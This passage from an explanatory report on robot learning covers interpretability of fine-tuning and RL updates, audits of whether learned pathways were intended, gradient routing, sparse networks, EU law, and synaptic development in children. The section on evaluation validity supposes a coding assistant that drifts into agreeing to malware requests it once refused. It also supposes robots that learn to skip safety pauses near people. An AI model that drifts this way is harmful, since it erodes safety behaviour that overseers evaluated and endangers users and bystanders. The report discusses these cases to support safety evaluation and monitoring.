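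Even when an update reuses existing circuits, its result can still be hard to predict. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) compared circuits in the language model Mistral-7B on four tasks and found that the circuits identified before fine-tuning did not predict how fine-tuning would change them. An engineer who has identified the circuits in a robot's policy should therefore expect to check them again after each update.

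### Where reinforcement learning differs from imitation

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as closely related to behaviour cloning, in which a robot learns to copy demonstrations. Comparisons of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in language models may therefore be relevant to robots, though a robot's movements differ from text in many ways.

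Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained language models by imitation and by reinforcement learning (RL), starting from the same weights and using the same dataset. Using crosscoders, they found many features specific to the imitation-trained models and far fewer specific to the RL-trained models. The imitation features appeared early and stayed, while the most distinctive RL features kept changing until late in training.

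The researchers used an L1 penalty and compared the lengths of directions, the approach Minder and colleagues had found unreliable. Some of the apparently new features may therefore have existed before the update. The contrast between the two methods could still be real, but the number of new features is doubtful. The imitating models also learned from complete solutions written by another model, so some of their features may reflect that model's style.

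Shi and colleagues then strengthened a few of the features in the original models, 50 in one and 16 in the other. With this change, the models correctly answered 12.5–56% of the questions that they had got wrong and the RL versions had got right. This suggests that RL made better use of abilities the models already had. However, the original models' score on these questions could only go up, and in a multiple-choice test even random changes would produce some correct answers. The fairest baseline would be to strengthen the same number of random features.

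*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits in a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on science questions. In the runs that learned the task best, the version trained with reinforcement learning (RL) kept 72.5% of the original circuit's attention heads, and the version trained by imitation kept 59.0%. The RL version started from the imitation-trained one, so the comparison tested adding RL after imitation, not replacing imitation with RL.

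The circuits were also very large. In the overall comparison, the imitating version's circuit contained 46.0% of the model's heads and kept 52% of the original circuit, while the same number of heads chosen at random would keep about 46%. The RL version's circuit contained 51.4% of the heads and kept 68%. The RL result is well above chance, but the imitation result is only slightly above it. Repeating the search on the same model might also produce different heads.

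Gupta and colleagues give better evidence of what an RL stage changed. They compared versions from before and after the final RL stage and found that suggested answers had more influence afterwards in almost every test. They then exchanged the attention patterns of six middle layers, which determine where each head gets its information, between the two versions. The share of the behavioural difference that moved was

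M = (result after the swap − receiver's own result) / (donor's result − receiver's own result)

For suggested answers, M was between 0.61 and 0.73 in two families of models and in both directions. In the main control test, swapping random sets of six layers gave an M below 0.3. But in one family, some earlier random sets had given values as high as the chosen layers did. The researchers realised afterwards that these sets included a layer with an important head from the same circuit, and excluded that layer from the later controls. The difference therefore passes through more than the six chosen layers.

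Researchers still disagree about how much RL can add. *Capsule Lens* (2026) describes studies in which RL only made existing solutions more likely, and others in which long RL training extended what a model could do. It also cites evidence that imitation can generalise well with suitable data and settings. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) suggests that the methods differ because a demonstration doesn't show which of its details matter, so a model trained by imitation has to absorb much irrelevant information, while rewards indicate what is relevant. For example, a robot that copies an operator might learn the operator's hesitations along with the grasp.

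On balance, RL seems to disturb existing mechanisms less than imitation does, but the tests of forgetting are stronger evidence for this than the measurements inside networks. RL also reduced forgetting in the robot simulations described earlier, but nearly eliminated it only when combined with an adapter.

### An experiment for a robot fleet

No published study appears to have made this whole comparison on a deployed robot's policy. Häon and colleagues noted in 2025 that there had been relatively little interpretability work in robotics. Grant and colleagues' study of five VLAs examined finished policies, as did Wulff and Cangelosi's study. The nearest example is the experiment that swapped whole parts of π0 between its versions before and after training on a new task. It showed which part contributed more to forgetting, but not which activations were responsible.

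A company with a fleet like AgiBot's could run the experiment on the weights from before and after one round of fleet learning. It should also train a control version from the old weights, for the same number of steps but on only the old data. Changes that appear in both new versions probably come from further training in general, not from the fleet's recent experience. Another version trained without the human corrections would help show what the robots learned from their own attempts.

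All the versions would process the same recordings: tasks the fleet had practised, tasks it hadn't, and rare situations such as a person reaching into the workspace. Engineers would compare the predicted movements first, then the activations at each layer and position. They should not average the activations over positions. Wulff and Cangelosi report a finding by Grant and colleagues that averaging destroys information the policy needs to act.

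The engineers would then use half of the tasks to choose a few layers, and test those layers on the other half by patching activations between versions while a robot or simulator runs. Suppose the old version succeeds in 60% of attempts and the new one in 90%. If patching the old activations into the chosen layers lowers the new version's success rate to 70%, it removes 20 of the 30 points gained, so M is about 0.67. If the same patch in random layers lowers the rate only to 85%, M is about 0.17, and the chosen layers account for much more of the improvement.

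Both versions would have to process the robot's current camera images at every step, and the engineers should avoid relying on the last layers. Otherwise the patch could determine the movement by itself, as in the earlier experiments with recorded activations.

To find out whether the update created a new mechanism, the engineers would look for the same features and circuits in the old version, including when it performs other tasks. A unit that now helps the robot regrasp a slipping bottle may already have done the same for shoes. If it did, the update extended an old mechanism to a new object. If the engineers find no counterpart in the old version using several methods, the mechanism is more likely to be new, although they may have missed one.

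## Deciding whether a learned pathway was intended

Version comparison can show that an update produced a pathway, but not whether anyone wanted it. "Learned" describes how a pathway came about, while "unintended" means that it differs from what people wanted. A learned pathway can be what the developers hoped for, and a pathway that engineers wired by hand can be unintended, for example if they connected the wrong sensor.

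Developers design some pathways directly, such as the route from System 1 to System 0 in Figure's robots. They can also choose the objective and the data to produce a pathway through training, as Figure did with balance. System 0 was trained to track human movement, which a robot can't do while falling over, so the weights that keep it upright are both learned and intended.

Other pathways are unforeseen but acceptable. Häon and colleagues found a link between the word "slow" and the arm's speed. Nobody specified that link, but a developer might be glad to have it. Still others go against what the developers wanted, as when π0.5 carried out a task after being told not to.

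Whether a pathway was intended also depends on whose intention counts. Suppose the person demonstrating a grasp always puts the cup in the same spot for convenience. That person chose the spot but didn't mean to teach it, and the engineer who ordered the demonstrations may not know about it. If the robot learns to reach for that spot, its behaviour results from human choices, though nobody made them for that purpose.

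### Why the weights don't show intent

Examining a network's weights cannot show whether a learned pathway was intended, because the same weights can be intended in one robot and not in another. For example, a two-input network might make a robot reach for any cup in view. A company that uses the robot to clear every cup from a conveyor belt wants this behavior. If another company installs the same weights on a café robot that should take a cup only when someone asks, the missing link to the instruction is a defect.

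Evidence that a pathway was intended has to come from a record of what people wanted, which they should write before the test. A developer who has already seen the result can describe almost any behaviour as intended, or loosen the claim until it fits. The record should be specific enough that a test could contradict it. For example, a test could contradict "if the cup moves, the gripper closes within 2 cm of its new position", whereas "the robot understands cups" is compatible with nearly any result. The record should also name the version of the weights and the conditions it covers, such as the size of the table and the kinds of cup.

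### Auditing a grasping robot

Suppose a robot should follow the cup rather than go to the cup's usual location. The developer first writes a claim that the gripper should close at a place determined by the cup's position in the camera image and the instruction that names the cup. The claim also lists what should make no difference, such as the tablecloth or the other objects. The auditor then changes one of these factors at a time and compares the result with the claim.

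Moving the cup is the obvious test, but two different faults could produce the same failure. The robot may go to fixed coordinates, like the coordinate-bound program that Grant and colleagues proposed for π0.5, or it may go to a position relative to the tray and the other objects. Moving the surroundings as well separates the two. With the robot's base in place and every move 12 cm in the same direction, the gripper's closing point should shift as follows:

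| What the auditor moves | If the robot follows the cup | If it goes to fixed coordinates | If it goes to a place in the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 12 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Everything except the cup | 0 cm | 0 cm | 12 cm |
| The cup and everything else | 12 cm | 0 cm | 12 cm |

A simple score for the first test is the gripper's shift divided by the cup's shift. If the cup moves 12 cm and the gripper moves 11.4 cm, the score is 0.95. An average of 0.5 is ambiguous, because the gripper might stop halfway every time, or go to the cup in half of the attempts and to the old spot in the other half. The auditor should record where the gripper closed in each attempt. Misses scattered around the cup suggest poor vision, while repeated returns to an empty spot suggest that the robot relies on position.

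The number of attempts limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the robot follows the cup in 20 of 20 placements, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Changing one input at a time can also miss inputs that work together. The hand-set network described earlier, which reaches only for a requested cup, has the output

ReLU(c) − ReLU(c − i)

If the auditor starts with no cup and no request, adding either one alone leaves the output at 0, so neither input seems to matter. If the auditor starts with both present, removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. An audit should therefore start from several conditions, including some in which the robot is already doing the task.

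The developer could also test the auditors by training one policy on demonstrations in which the cup never moves and another on demonstrations in which its position varies, then giving them both without saying which is which. The auditors' access may greatly affect their results, as it did for the AI agents in Minder and colleagues' experiments, so a robot audit could compare auditors who only watch the robot with others who can also read its activations or its training data.

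### Checking the claim inside the network

A robot can pass every behavioural test even if its network doesn't work the way its developer claims. Causal abstraction is a formal way to check such a claim. The developer writes the claim as a small causal model, a set of variables with rules for how they affect one another. The auditor then matches each variable to some of the network's activations and tests whether changing those activations has the effect the causal model predicts.

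For the hand-set network, the model could have a variable B, for "blocked", which is true when a cup is in view and nobody has asked for it. The robot reaches if a cup is in view and B is false. The second hidden unit, ReLU(c − i), should correspond to B. In general, the requirement is

τ(N(x; h ← h′)) = M(τ(x); V ← τ(h′))

N is the network and M is the causal model. On the left, the auditor runs N on input x, replaces activation h with the value h′ from another run, and uses a rule τ to translate the output into M's terms. On the right, the auditor translates x first and sets the corresponding variable V in M. The two results should agree.

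When a cup is in view and someone has asked for it, the second unit is 0 and the output is 1. Replacing that unit's value with the 1 from a run without a request lowers the output to 0. Setting B to true in the model also stops the reach, so the network and the model agree. Each of the two runs has four possible inputs, which gives 16 combinations. The network and the model agree on all 16 if τ maps an output above 0.5 to "reach" and any other output to "don't reach".

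Two of those combinations give an output of −1 because they put the blocking signal into a run without a cup. The network never enters that state by itself, so agreement there is weak evidence of how it normally works. The translation rule τ is a larger problem. If its complexity is unlimited, it can do the calculation that the network was supposed to do. Even with a simple rule, several models may fit, as in Méloux and colleagues' tiny XOR network.

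A robot's camera also produces too many images to test them all, so the auditor can establish agreement only for the cases tested. The method can show that a pathway matches the written model, but the model is evidence of intent only because the developer wrote it first.

### Networks that are easier to audit

Developers can make such an audit easier by controlling where a function forms, most simply by building separate modules. If only one module receives the instruction, an auditor knows where to start. The auditor may still need to check the other modules, since π0.5's action expert also held some information about the goal.

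Gradient routing controls which part of a network learns from which examples. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe a method that multiplies gradients by masks, numbers that depend on the training example. In its simplest form, the update for one weight is

w_new = w − η · α · ∂L/∂w

The example changes the weight as usual when α is 1 and not at all when α is 0. The masks affect only learning, so signals still pass through all of the network's units when it runs.

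Suppose the two-input network should reach when it sees a cup, and also when someone tells it to hold out its hand. All six weights start at 0.1. Without routing, each hidden unit learns half of each skill, so removing either unit damages both skills. With routing, the cup examples can change only the first unit's weights, and the spoken examples can change only the second unit's. After training, a1, v1, b2 and v2 are about 0.95, and a2 and b1 are still 0.1.

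Removing the second unit lowers the response to the spoken command from 1 to about 0.10, and the response to the cup only to about 0.90. Routing has nearly separated the skills, but each unit still contributes slightly to the other unit's skill through its untrained weight.

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first half of these numbers and 5–9 to the second half, and added a penalty that favoured small values. A separate network that saw only the second half could rebuild 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation doesn't happen by default, since a network trained only on one group of digits could rebuild the other quite well.

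Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in the middle layers of a language model with 303 million parameters. Related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became linked to the same number, although nobody had routed them there. They call this absorption, and it helps when a developer can label only some of the relevant examples. In a test on children's stories, they routed words from stories about forests and trees to extra units and then deleted the units. When only some of these stories were labelled, this removed the subject better than leaving the labelled stories out of training. But the chosen part of the network can also absorb more than the developer intended, so deleting it might remove something useful.

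Deleting the units made the language model somewhat worse at other stories, and Cloud and colleagues repaired the damage with a few more training steps. Their test closest to robotics used a simple grid world, where an agent learned to go to two kinds of square. Disabling the module for one kind steered the agent towards the other, even when only 1% of the training data had labels. A robot developer might use the same approach to put "slow down near people" in a known module, but a kitchen seen through a camera is far more complex than a grid world.

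### Networks with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took another approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

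They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They removed a unit by fixing it at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model when the two models had the same overall prediction error. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Running the model with only the circuit's units active preserved the skill, and disabling just those units severely damaged it.

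Another circuit shows how this could help an auditor find an unintended pathway. The model had to decide whether a list in the code was nested inside another list. It averaged a bracket signal over all the preceding text, when it should have counted open brackets. Two brackets average 0.2 over 10 symbols but only 0.02 over 100, so a long enough nested list should look as if it weren't nested. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

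Making the weights sparser made the models easier to interpret but, at a fixed total size, worse at predicting text. Gao and colleagues describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and haven't found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while most VLAs have billions. Examining each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day, even though they had chosen tasks that looked simple. They also have a preliminary method for training a sparse, readable stand-in alongside an existing ordinary model, which would suit robots better if it works at scale.

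A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike those of ordinary models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. Since nearly all the weights are zero, the share of nonzero weights that can be explained is the more useful figure.

### What European law requires

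The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027. It contains rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", but its list of definitions doesn't explain the phrase. The phrase seems to cover a robot that updates its own weights. It is less clear whether it covers a robot whose policy was trained before sale and then stayed fixed. The regulation may not apply to some home robots, because it excludes household appliances that certain electrical and radio equipment laws already cover.

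The strictest procedure applies to self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping the robot when a person comes close. An outside body must assess these systems, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. If the system is built into a larger machine, only the system needs this assessment. A learned grasping policy with no protective function probably wouldn't need it.

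Under the European Union's rules, intent matters in the risk assessment, where the manufacturer must consider hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour. A pathway that nobody foresaw is hard to include, and the regulation deals with such cases mainly by limiting what the machine may do. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Changes the machine makes to its own settings or rules while learning must not create a hazard.

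These limits are a loose kind of written claim. A gripper that always goes to the cup's usual spot stays within its task and its movement space, so it could meet the legal limits and still fail the grasping audit. The record-keeping rules are more useful to an auditor. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and to keep data on the decisions of software-based safety systems for one year.

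The regulation also covers changes after sale. A digital change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. A planned update to a fleet's weights would therefore not count, even if it made the robots behave quite differently. The general safety requirements would still apply to the machine.

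The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", according to the definition on the AI Act Explorer. The word "may" means that a system with fixed weights can also be covered. As adopted in 2024, the act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to guard against biased outputs feeding back into later learning. These systems do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment.

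Most of this will now apply to robots indirectly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on monitoring products after sale. The AI Act's recitals, quoted by the AI Act Explorer, describe that monitoring as key to dealing with systems that continue to "learn". The list of provisions to carry over omits the article that exempts changes planned in advance, so the Machinery Regulation's own wording on planned changes may govern robots instead.

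Until the new requirements exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards to show that their AI systems comply. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the reform's effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

### How long an evaluation stays valid

An evaluation describes only the version of a system that people tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users. Evaluators confirm that it refuses to write malware. Users then push back on refusals, often for legitimate reasons, and the assistant learns that agreeing usually satisfies them. After six months it may agree to requests it refused in the test, even though nobody attacked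 it or decided to change it.

Something similar could happen in a fleet of robots rewarded only for finishing a task. Pausing when a hand comes near the cup takes time and sometimes leaves the task unfinished, so training might make the pauses rarer. This would raise the average success rate but also make the robots more dangerous.

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails dangerously in fewer than 1% of attempts takes about 300 attempts without such a failure. Those attempts count towards the next version only if there is reason to think that the relevant behaviour hasn't changed. A fleet like AgiBot's gets new weights too often to repeat 300 physical attempts for every version.

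The Oxford essay is right that memory, which leaves the weights unchanged, is easier to correct than learning in the weights, because someone can delete a harmful document. But either can make an evaluation out of date. A robot that stores new movement capsules can behave differently from the one evaluators tested, even though its weights are the same. The essay also overstates how far current law is written for finished products, since both EU laws mention systems that change after sale. Its point is more accurate for the risk assessment, which relies on what the manufacturer could foresee at the time of sale.

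The essay proposes limiting how far a system may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and requiring a new evaluation beyond that limit. Drift would have to be measured by behaviour on set tests, because a change to a single weight can reverse what a robot does. The essay also proposes separating stable components, which hold the safety behaviour, from components that keep learning. CLARE's frozen adapters are an example of stable components, but its software can switch to a different adapter, so a stable component can stay intact but go unused.

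The essay also suggests monitoring the mechanisms behind safe behaviour after every update, which it compares to checking that the brakes are still connected to the wheels. This could reveal damage before the behaviour changes, although the essay acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet. But monitoring one mechanism could miss a fault elsewhere. In the network that reaches only for requested cups, the second unit acts as the brake. If an update doubles the first unit's outgoing weight, the output for an unrequested cup becomes 2 − 1 = 1, and the robot reaches for it. The second unit's weights and activation are unchanged, so inspecting only that unit would miss the fault, but a single trial with an unrequested cup would expose it.

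## How a child's brain changes with learning, and how robots differ

A child's brain forms new connections as the child gains experience. It also loses connections on a large scale, and much of this happens whatever the child is learning. Most robots' networks don't form new connections with experience, although the comparison people often make between a robot that learns and a growing child suggests that they do.

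A synapse is the junction where one nerve cell, or neuron, passes signals to another. As a child learns, new synapses form, existing ones become stronger or weaker, and some disappear. A change in a synapse's strength is roughly like a change to a weight in an artificial network, while the formation or loss of a synapse is a change in structure. Most synapses that excite the receiving neuron sit on dendritic spines, tiny knobs on the neuron's branches. Researchers often count spines because they can see them under a microscope.

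### How many synapses, and at what age

Huttenlocher's *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) counted synapses in one layer of the frontal cortex in 21 brains, from newborns to people aged 90. Adults up to age 72 averaged about 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre. Newborns were already in the adult range, although their synapses looked immature. The density peaked between ages one and two, at about 50% above the adult average, and then fell until about age 16.

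Synapse density peaks about three months after birth in the auditory cortex, which processes sound, and between four and eight months in the main visual area. The net loss of synapses ends by age 12 in the auditory cortex, several years earlier than in the frontal cortex.

The loss may go on much longer than the 1979 study suggested. Petanjek, Judaš and colleagues (2011), in *Extraordinary neoteny of synaptic spines in the human prefrontal cortex*, counted spines in a frontal area important for planning and self-control. Spine density in childhood was more than twice the adult level and didn't settle to that level until about age 30. Huttenlocher could easily have missed this because his sample included only one person between 15 and 32.

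Synapse density can fall even when no synapses are lost. If the same number of synapses spreads through tissue that has grown by 20%, the density falls by about 17%. *Pyramidal cell development* points out that the best-known counts in humans and monkeys did not correct for growth of the cortex or for cell death. Petanjek and colleagues' result is less open to this objection because they counted spines along a fixed length of branch, and the branches of these neurons reach their adult length in the third year of life. If the density halves after that, the neuron has lost about half its spines.

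The age at which the loss ends is less certain. Each brain in these studies came from a different person, so no study followed one child's synapses over time. *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment* describes another sample in which spine numbers fell by half between the mid-twenties and 40, and warns that the many older people in Huttenlocher's sample may have affected his results.

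Petanjek and colleagues write that it may seem paradoxical for people to learn the most while they are losing synapses. This is less puzzling if learning depends on which connections remain as well as how many.

### Growth that happens anyway

Synapses begin to form in the human cortex more than three months before birth, when the child has seen nothing and learned very little. Some later growth and loss of synapses also seems to follow a schedule that doesn't depend on what a particular child does.

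*Experience and Brain Development* (Greenough, Black and Wallace, 1987) distinguishes two ways the brain stores information from experience. "Experience-expectant" storage is for information that practically every member of the species encounters, such as the basic elements of visual patterns. The brain produces surplus synapses in advance, and ordinary experience helps select which survive. "Experience-dependent" storage is for information particular to one individual, such as how to ride a bicycle, and can involve new synapses that form in response to the experience.

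Counts of dendritic spines in human brains show that a 30-year-old has fewer than a five-year-old, but not whether experience selected the ones that remain. The review *The Protracted Maturation of Associative Layer IIIC Pyramidal Neurons* calls this pruning "environmentally driven", but the mechanism it describes for the environment's effect is still a proposal.

To attribute a change in synapses to learning, researchers need to compare the brain with one that didn't have the experience, much as an engineer needs an untrained copy of a network. In *Deficit in Motor Training-Induced Clustering, but Not Stabilization, of New Dendritic Spines*, young mice practised a skill with one forelimb. The untrained half of their brains still lost spines over eight days, probably as part of normal development. Without that comparison, the researchers might have attributed such losses to practice.

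### Watching connections form in mice

In December 2009, *Nature* published two studies in which researchers watched connections form between neurons as mice learned a movement. Both groups used mice with fluorescent neurons and repeatedly photographed the same dendritic spines through the skull.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Rapid formation and selective stabilization of synapses for enduring motor memories*, taught one-month-old mice to reach for a seed. Within an hour of the first session, new spines in the relevant part of the motor cortex amounted to 10.6% of the number there the day before, compared with 4.7% in untrained mice. Mice that reached for a seed too far away to grasp had no such increase, and neither did mice that practised for days without learning, so movement alone doesn't explain the growth.

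From the second day, the trained mice also lost more of their old spines than untrained mice did. By day 16 the total number of spines had returned to the level in untrained mice, but many of the connections were different. In the trained mice, 42.3% of the spines formed in the first four days were still there on day 120, compared with 13.5% in the untrained ones.

Mice that had learned the task when young were still good at it after four months without practice. Retraining them produced no extra spines, but teaching them a new skill, handling pieces of capellini pasta, did. During that training, the mice kept 95.6% of the lasting spines they had formed while learning the first skill. Xu and colleagues infer that different skills use different sets of synapses. This could help explain why mice keep the first skill when they learn a second, while many artificial networks lose it. However,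 a spine can survive and still change in strength, so the spine count doesn't rule out changes to the first skill's synapses.

The other study found that far fewer new spines last. Yang, Pan and Gan, in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, trained mice to run on an accelerating rod. Two days of training raised the share of new spines by about 5 to 7 percentage points, while running a similar distance on a slow rod had no effect. More than three quarters of the new spines disappeared within two weeks, and only 2 of 42 lasted at least three months.

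The gap between 42% and 5% is probably due in part to the length of training, which was 16 days in the first study and two in the second. Yang and colleagues found that longer training preserved more of the new spines. Xu and colleagues also waited four days before identifying the new spines they followed, by which time many short-lived ones would have disappeared. The 5% figure also comes from a small sample, in which two of 42 spines survived, so the true share could be as high as about 16%.

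Lasting changes to a small fraction of spines may be enough to retain a learned skill. Yang and colleagues estimate that the spines a mouse forms in two days of learning and keeps for life make up about 0.04% of the total, or about two million spines. A week into training, the mice that had kept more of their earliest new spines ran better (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). Performance was almost unrelated to the total number of new spines accumulated by then.

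Later research supports the link between new spines and learning, but not every detail. *Presynaptic supervision of cortical spine dynamics in motor learning* also found that spine formation accompanied improvement at reaching. The study that compared the two halves of the brain confirmed that training produced new spines and stabilised them. However, it found that the loss of old spines fell after one day of training, and that after eight days neither the extra formation nor the reduced loss was still visible. *Cortical circuit dynamics underlying motor skill learning* describes rat experiments in which the number of synapses rose with training. Some of those counts came from a different layer of the cortex, so they don't contradict a return to normal in the layer that Xu and colleagues studied.

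These are correlations, and the spines could have accompanied the learning without storing it. *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity* describes an experiment by Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues that tested this. They put a light-sensitive protein into the spines that had recently grown or formed as mice learned to stay on a rotating rod. Blue light then shrank those spines, and the mice lost the skill. This is much stronger evidence that the spines stored the learning, for the same reason that changing a robot network's activations is better evidence of what they do than reading them with a probe.

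### From mice to children

None of this shows directly what happens when a child learns to hold a spoon. The method requires genetic modification, anaesthesia and repeated microscopy, so it can't be used on children. The images also show only the outermost branches of one type of neuron.

Timing transfers especially poorly between species. According to Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (*In the Light of Evolution*, 2014), synapse formation peaks in early infancy in macaque monkeys and in mid-childhood in humans. In macaques, the areas of the cortex also develop together, while in humans the frontal areas lag behind. If a monkey's timetable is a poor guide to a child's, a mouse's is probably worse. We therefore can't infer much about how long a toddler needs to grow new spines from the hour that a mouse needed.

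Children also learn a great deal by imitation, which the mice didn't. Young zebra finches learn their song from an adult, and *Rapid spine stabilization and synaptic enhancement* examined spines in the brain area that links hearing to the control of song. In birds whose spines had been appearing and disappearing quickly, hearing a tutor for the first time stabilised and enlarged spines within 24 hours. Birds with more turnover beforehand also tended to become better imitators. Since mice and birds show similar changes, something similar probably happens in children, but nobody has measured it.

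### Can a genome specify a brain?

A newborn's brain already has much of its structure. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from inherited structure rather than clever learning. Foals, for example, can walk within hours of birth.

Zador's argument also has to explain how inheritance could produce so much wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. Suppose that a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of the connections would need

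10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Listing every connection in a human brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the human genome can hold, so the genome has to encode rules that produce connections instead. Zador calls this constraint a genomic bottleneck. The small worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections. Listing those connections takes about 63,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds some 200 million bits, so it could in principle specify every one.

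A simulation by Knight, Senk and Nowotny (2025), in *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks*, shows how little such a rule needs to contain. The chance that a new connection forms between two neurons depends on the distance d between their positions:

P(d) = p · exp(−d²/2σ²)

If σ is 100 micrometres, a neuron 100 micrometres away is 61% as likely to connect as one at distance zero, and a neuron 300 micrometres away is about 1% as likely. Two numbers, p and σ, set the chance of a connection for every possible pair. The rule for forming connections ignores the neurons' activity, but the rule for removing them depends on it, because signals strengthen or weaken each connection and weak ones are more likely to disappear. The resulting wiring reflects patterns in the network's input that neither rule specifies.

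The calculation sets a limit on what genes can specify, but it doesn't show how much of behaviour is innate. It could equally be an argument for learning, since whatever the genome can't specify has to come from experience or chance. Researchers who emphasise learning also cite the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that once computers became fast enough, general methods of search and learning repeatedly overtook systems with built-in human knowledge.

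Both could be right, because Zador was mainly explaining animals and Sutton was advising engineers. A foal has to walk before it has had much chance to learn, while a developer can give a robot years of simulated practice before selling the first real one.

### Is pretraining like evolution?

A robot's architecture can be compared to a genome, and its pretraining to evolution. The first comparison works reasonably well, because both the genome and the architecture exist before the individual learns anything and both limit what it can learn. A child can't learn to see ultraviolet light as a bee does, just as Figure's System 0 can't learn to see without a camera.

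Pretraining is harder to match with anything in biology. Like evolution, it takes place before the robot's own experience and gives the robot a useful start. But a child inherits compressed rules for building a brain and none of the synapses its parents formed while learning, whereas a robot receives the finished weights. At 16 bits per weight, a VLA with 3 billion parameters holds 48 billion bits, about eight times as many as the human genome, so pretraining has no comparable limit on how much information it can pass on.

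Its content also differs, since pictures and text that people made are closer to culture than to instinct. Evolution has no goal and keeps whatever helped animals reproduce, while developers choose both the data and the measure of success. Gaier and Ha's search for wiring is a better artificial counterpart to evolution because it passed on wiring but no trained weights.

### Training a network on one child's experience

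One way to test the comparison is to train a network on some of a child's experience. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on the head at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said. If the child was awake for 12 hours a day, the video covers about 1% of the child's waking time in those months.

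The network learned to give matching lists of numbers to a video frame and the words spoken at that moment, and different lists to frames and words from different moments. Nobody labelled the objects. In tests, it was given a written word such as "ball" and had to pick the right picture out of four. It was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and it also recognised some objects that looked different from those in the child's home.

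This is good evidence that a learner can connect many words with things from a small amount of a child's experience, without built-in knowledge of language. It isn't evidence that children do it the same way. The network received separate written words, while a child has to find words in a stream of sound. The network could also go over the same recordings many times, and it benefited from the child's choices about where to look and what to pick up.

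### Critical periods without new wiring

A critical period is a stage of development in which missing an experience does lasting harm. If doctors remove a baby's cataract too late, for example, the child's sight may never fully recover. A growing brain loses spare synapses, but this may not be the only cause of the harm.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto tested the idea on image-recognition networks with fixed wiring, in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They blurred the training images at first, somewhat as a cataract would, and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network never became as accurate as one trained on sharp images from the start, even with plenty of further training. Turning the early images upside down did no lasting harm, because it left fine detail intact and the network could still learn to detect edges and textures.

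They also measured how strongly the network's predictions depended on its weights, using a quantity called Fisher information. For a single weight w, it is

F(w) = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w)²

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to answer y for image x. A large F means that a small change to w would alter the predictions a lot. The total rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the network was most vulnerable to blur around the time of the rise. Achille and colleagues describe this as a change in effective connectivity, although no connection appeared or disappeared.

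A critical period therefore doesn't require structural change, though children's critical periods may still have a different cause. The result suggests that robot developers can't always make up for poor early training data by adding better data later. But the experiments used image classifiers, and a robot policy that starts from a pretrained network has already been through its earliest training.

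### Child and robot side by side

The table compares a child with a typical robot whose policy is a VLA. Some robots described earlier differ from this typical robot in some way.

| | Child | Typical robot with a VLA |
|---|---|---|
| When does learning happen? | Throughout life, while the child acts | Mostly before delivery, then in updates |
| Who chooses the experience? | The child, the people around the child, and chance | Mainly developers, through data and tasks |
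| Does the wiring change? | Yes, with net loss in some areas into the twenties | Normally only when engineers release a new design |
| How much experience? | About 22,000 waking hours by the age of five | Up to tens of thousands of hours of robot data, plus images and text from the web |
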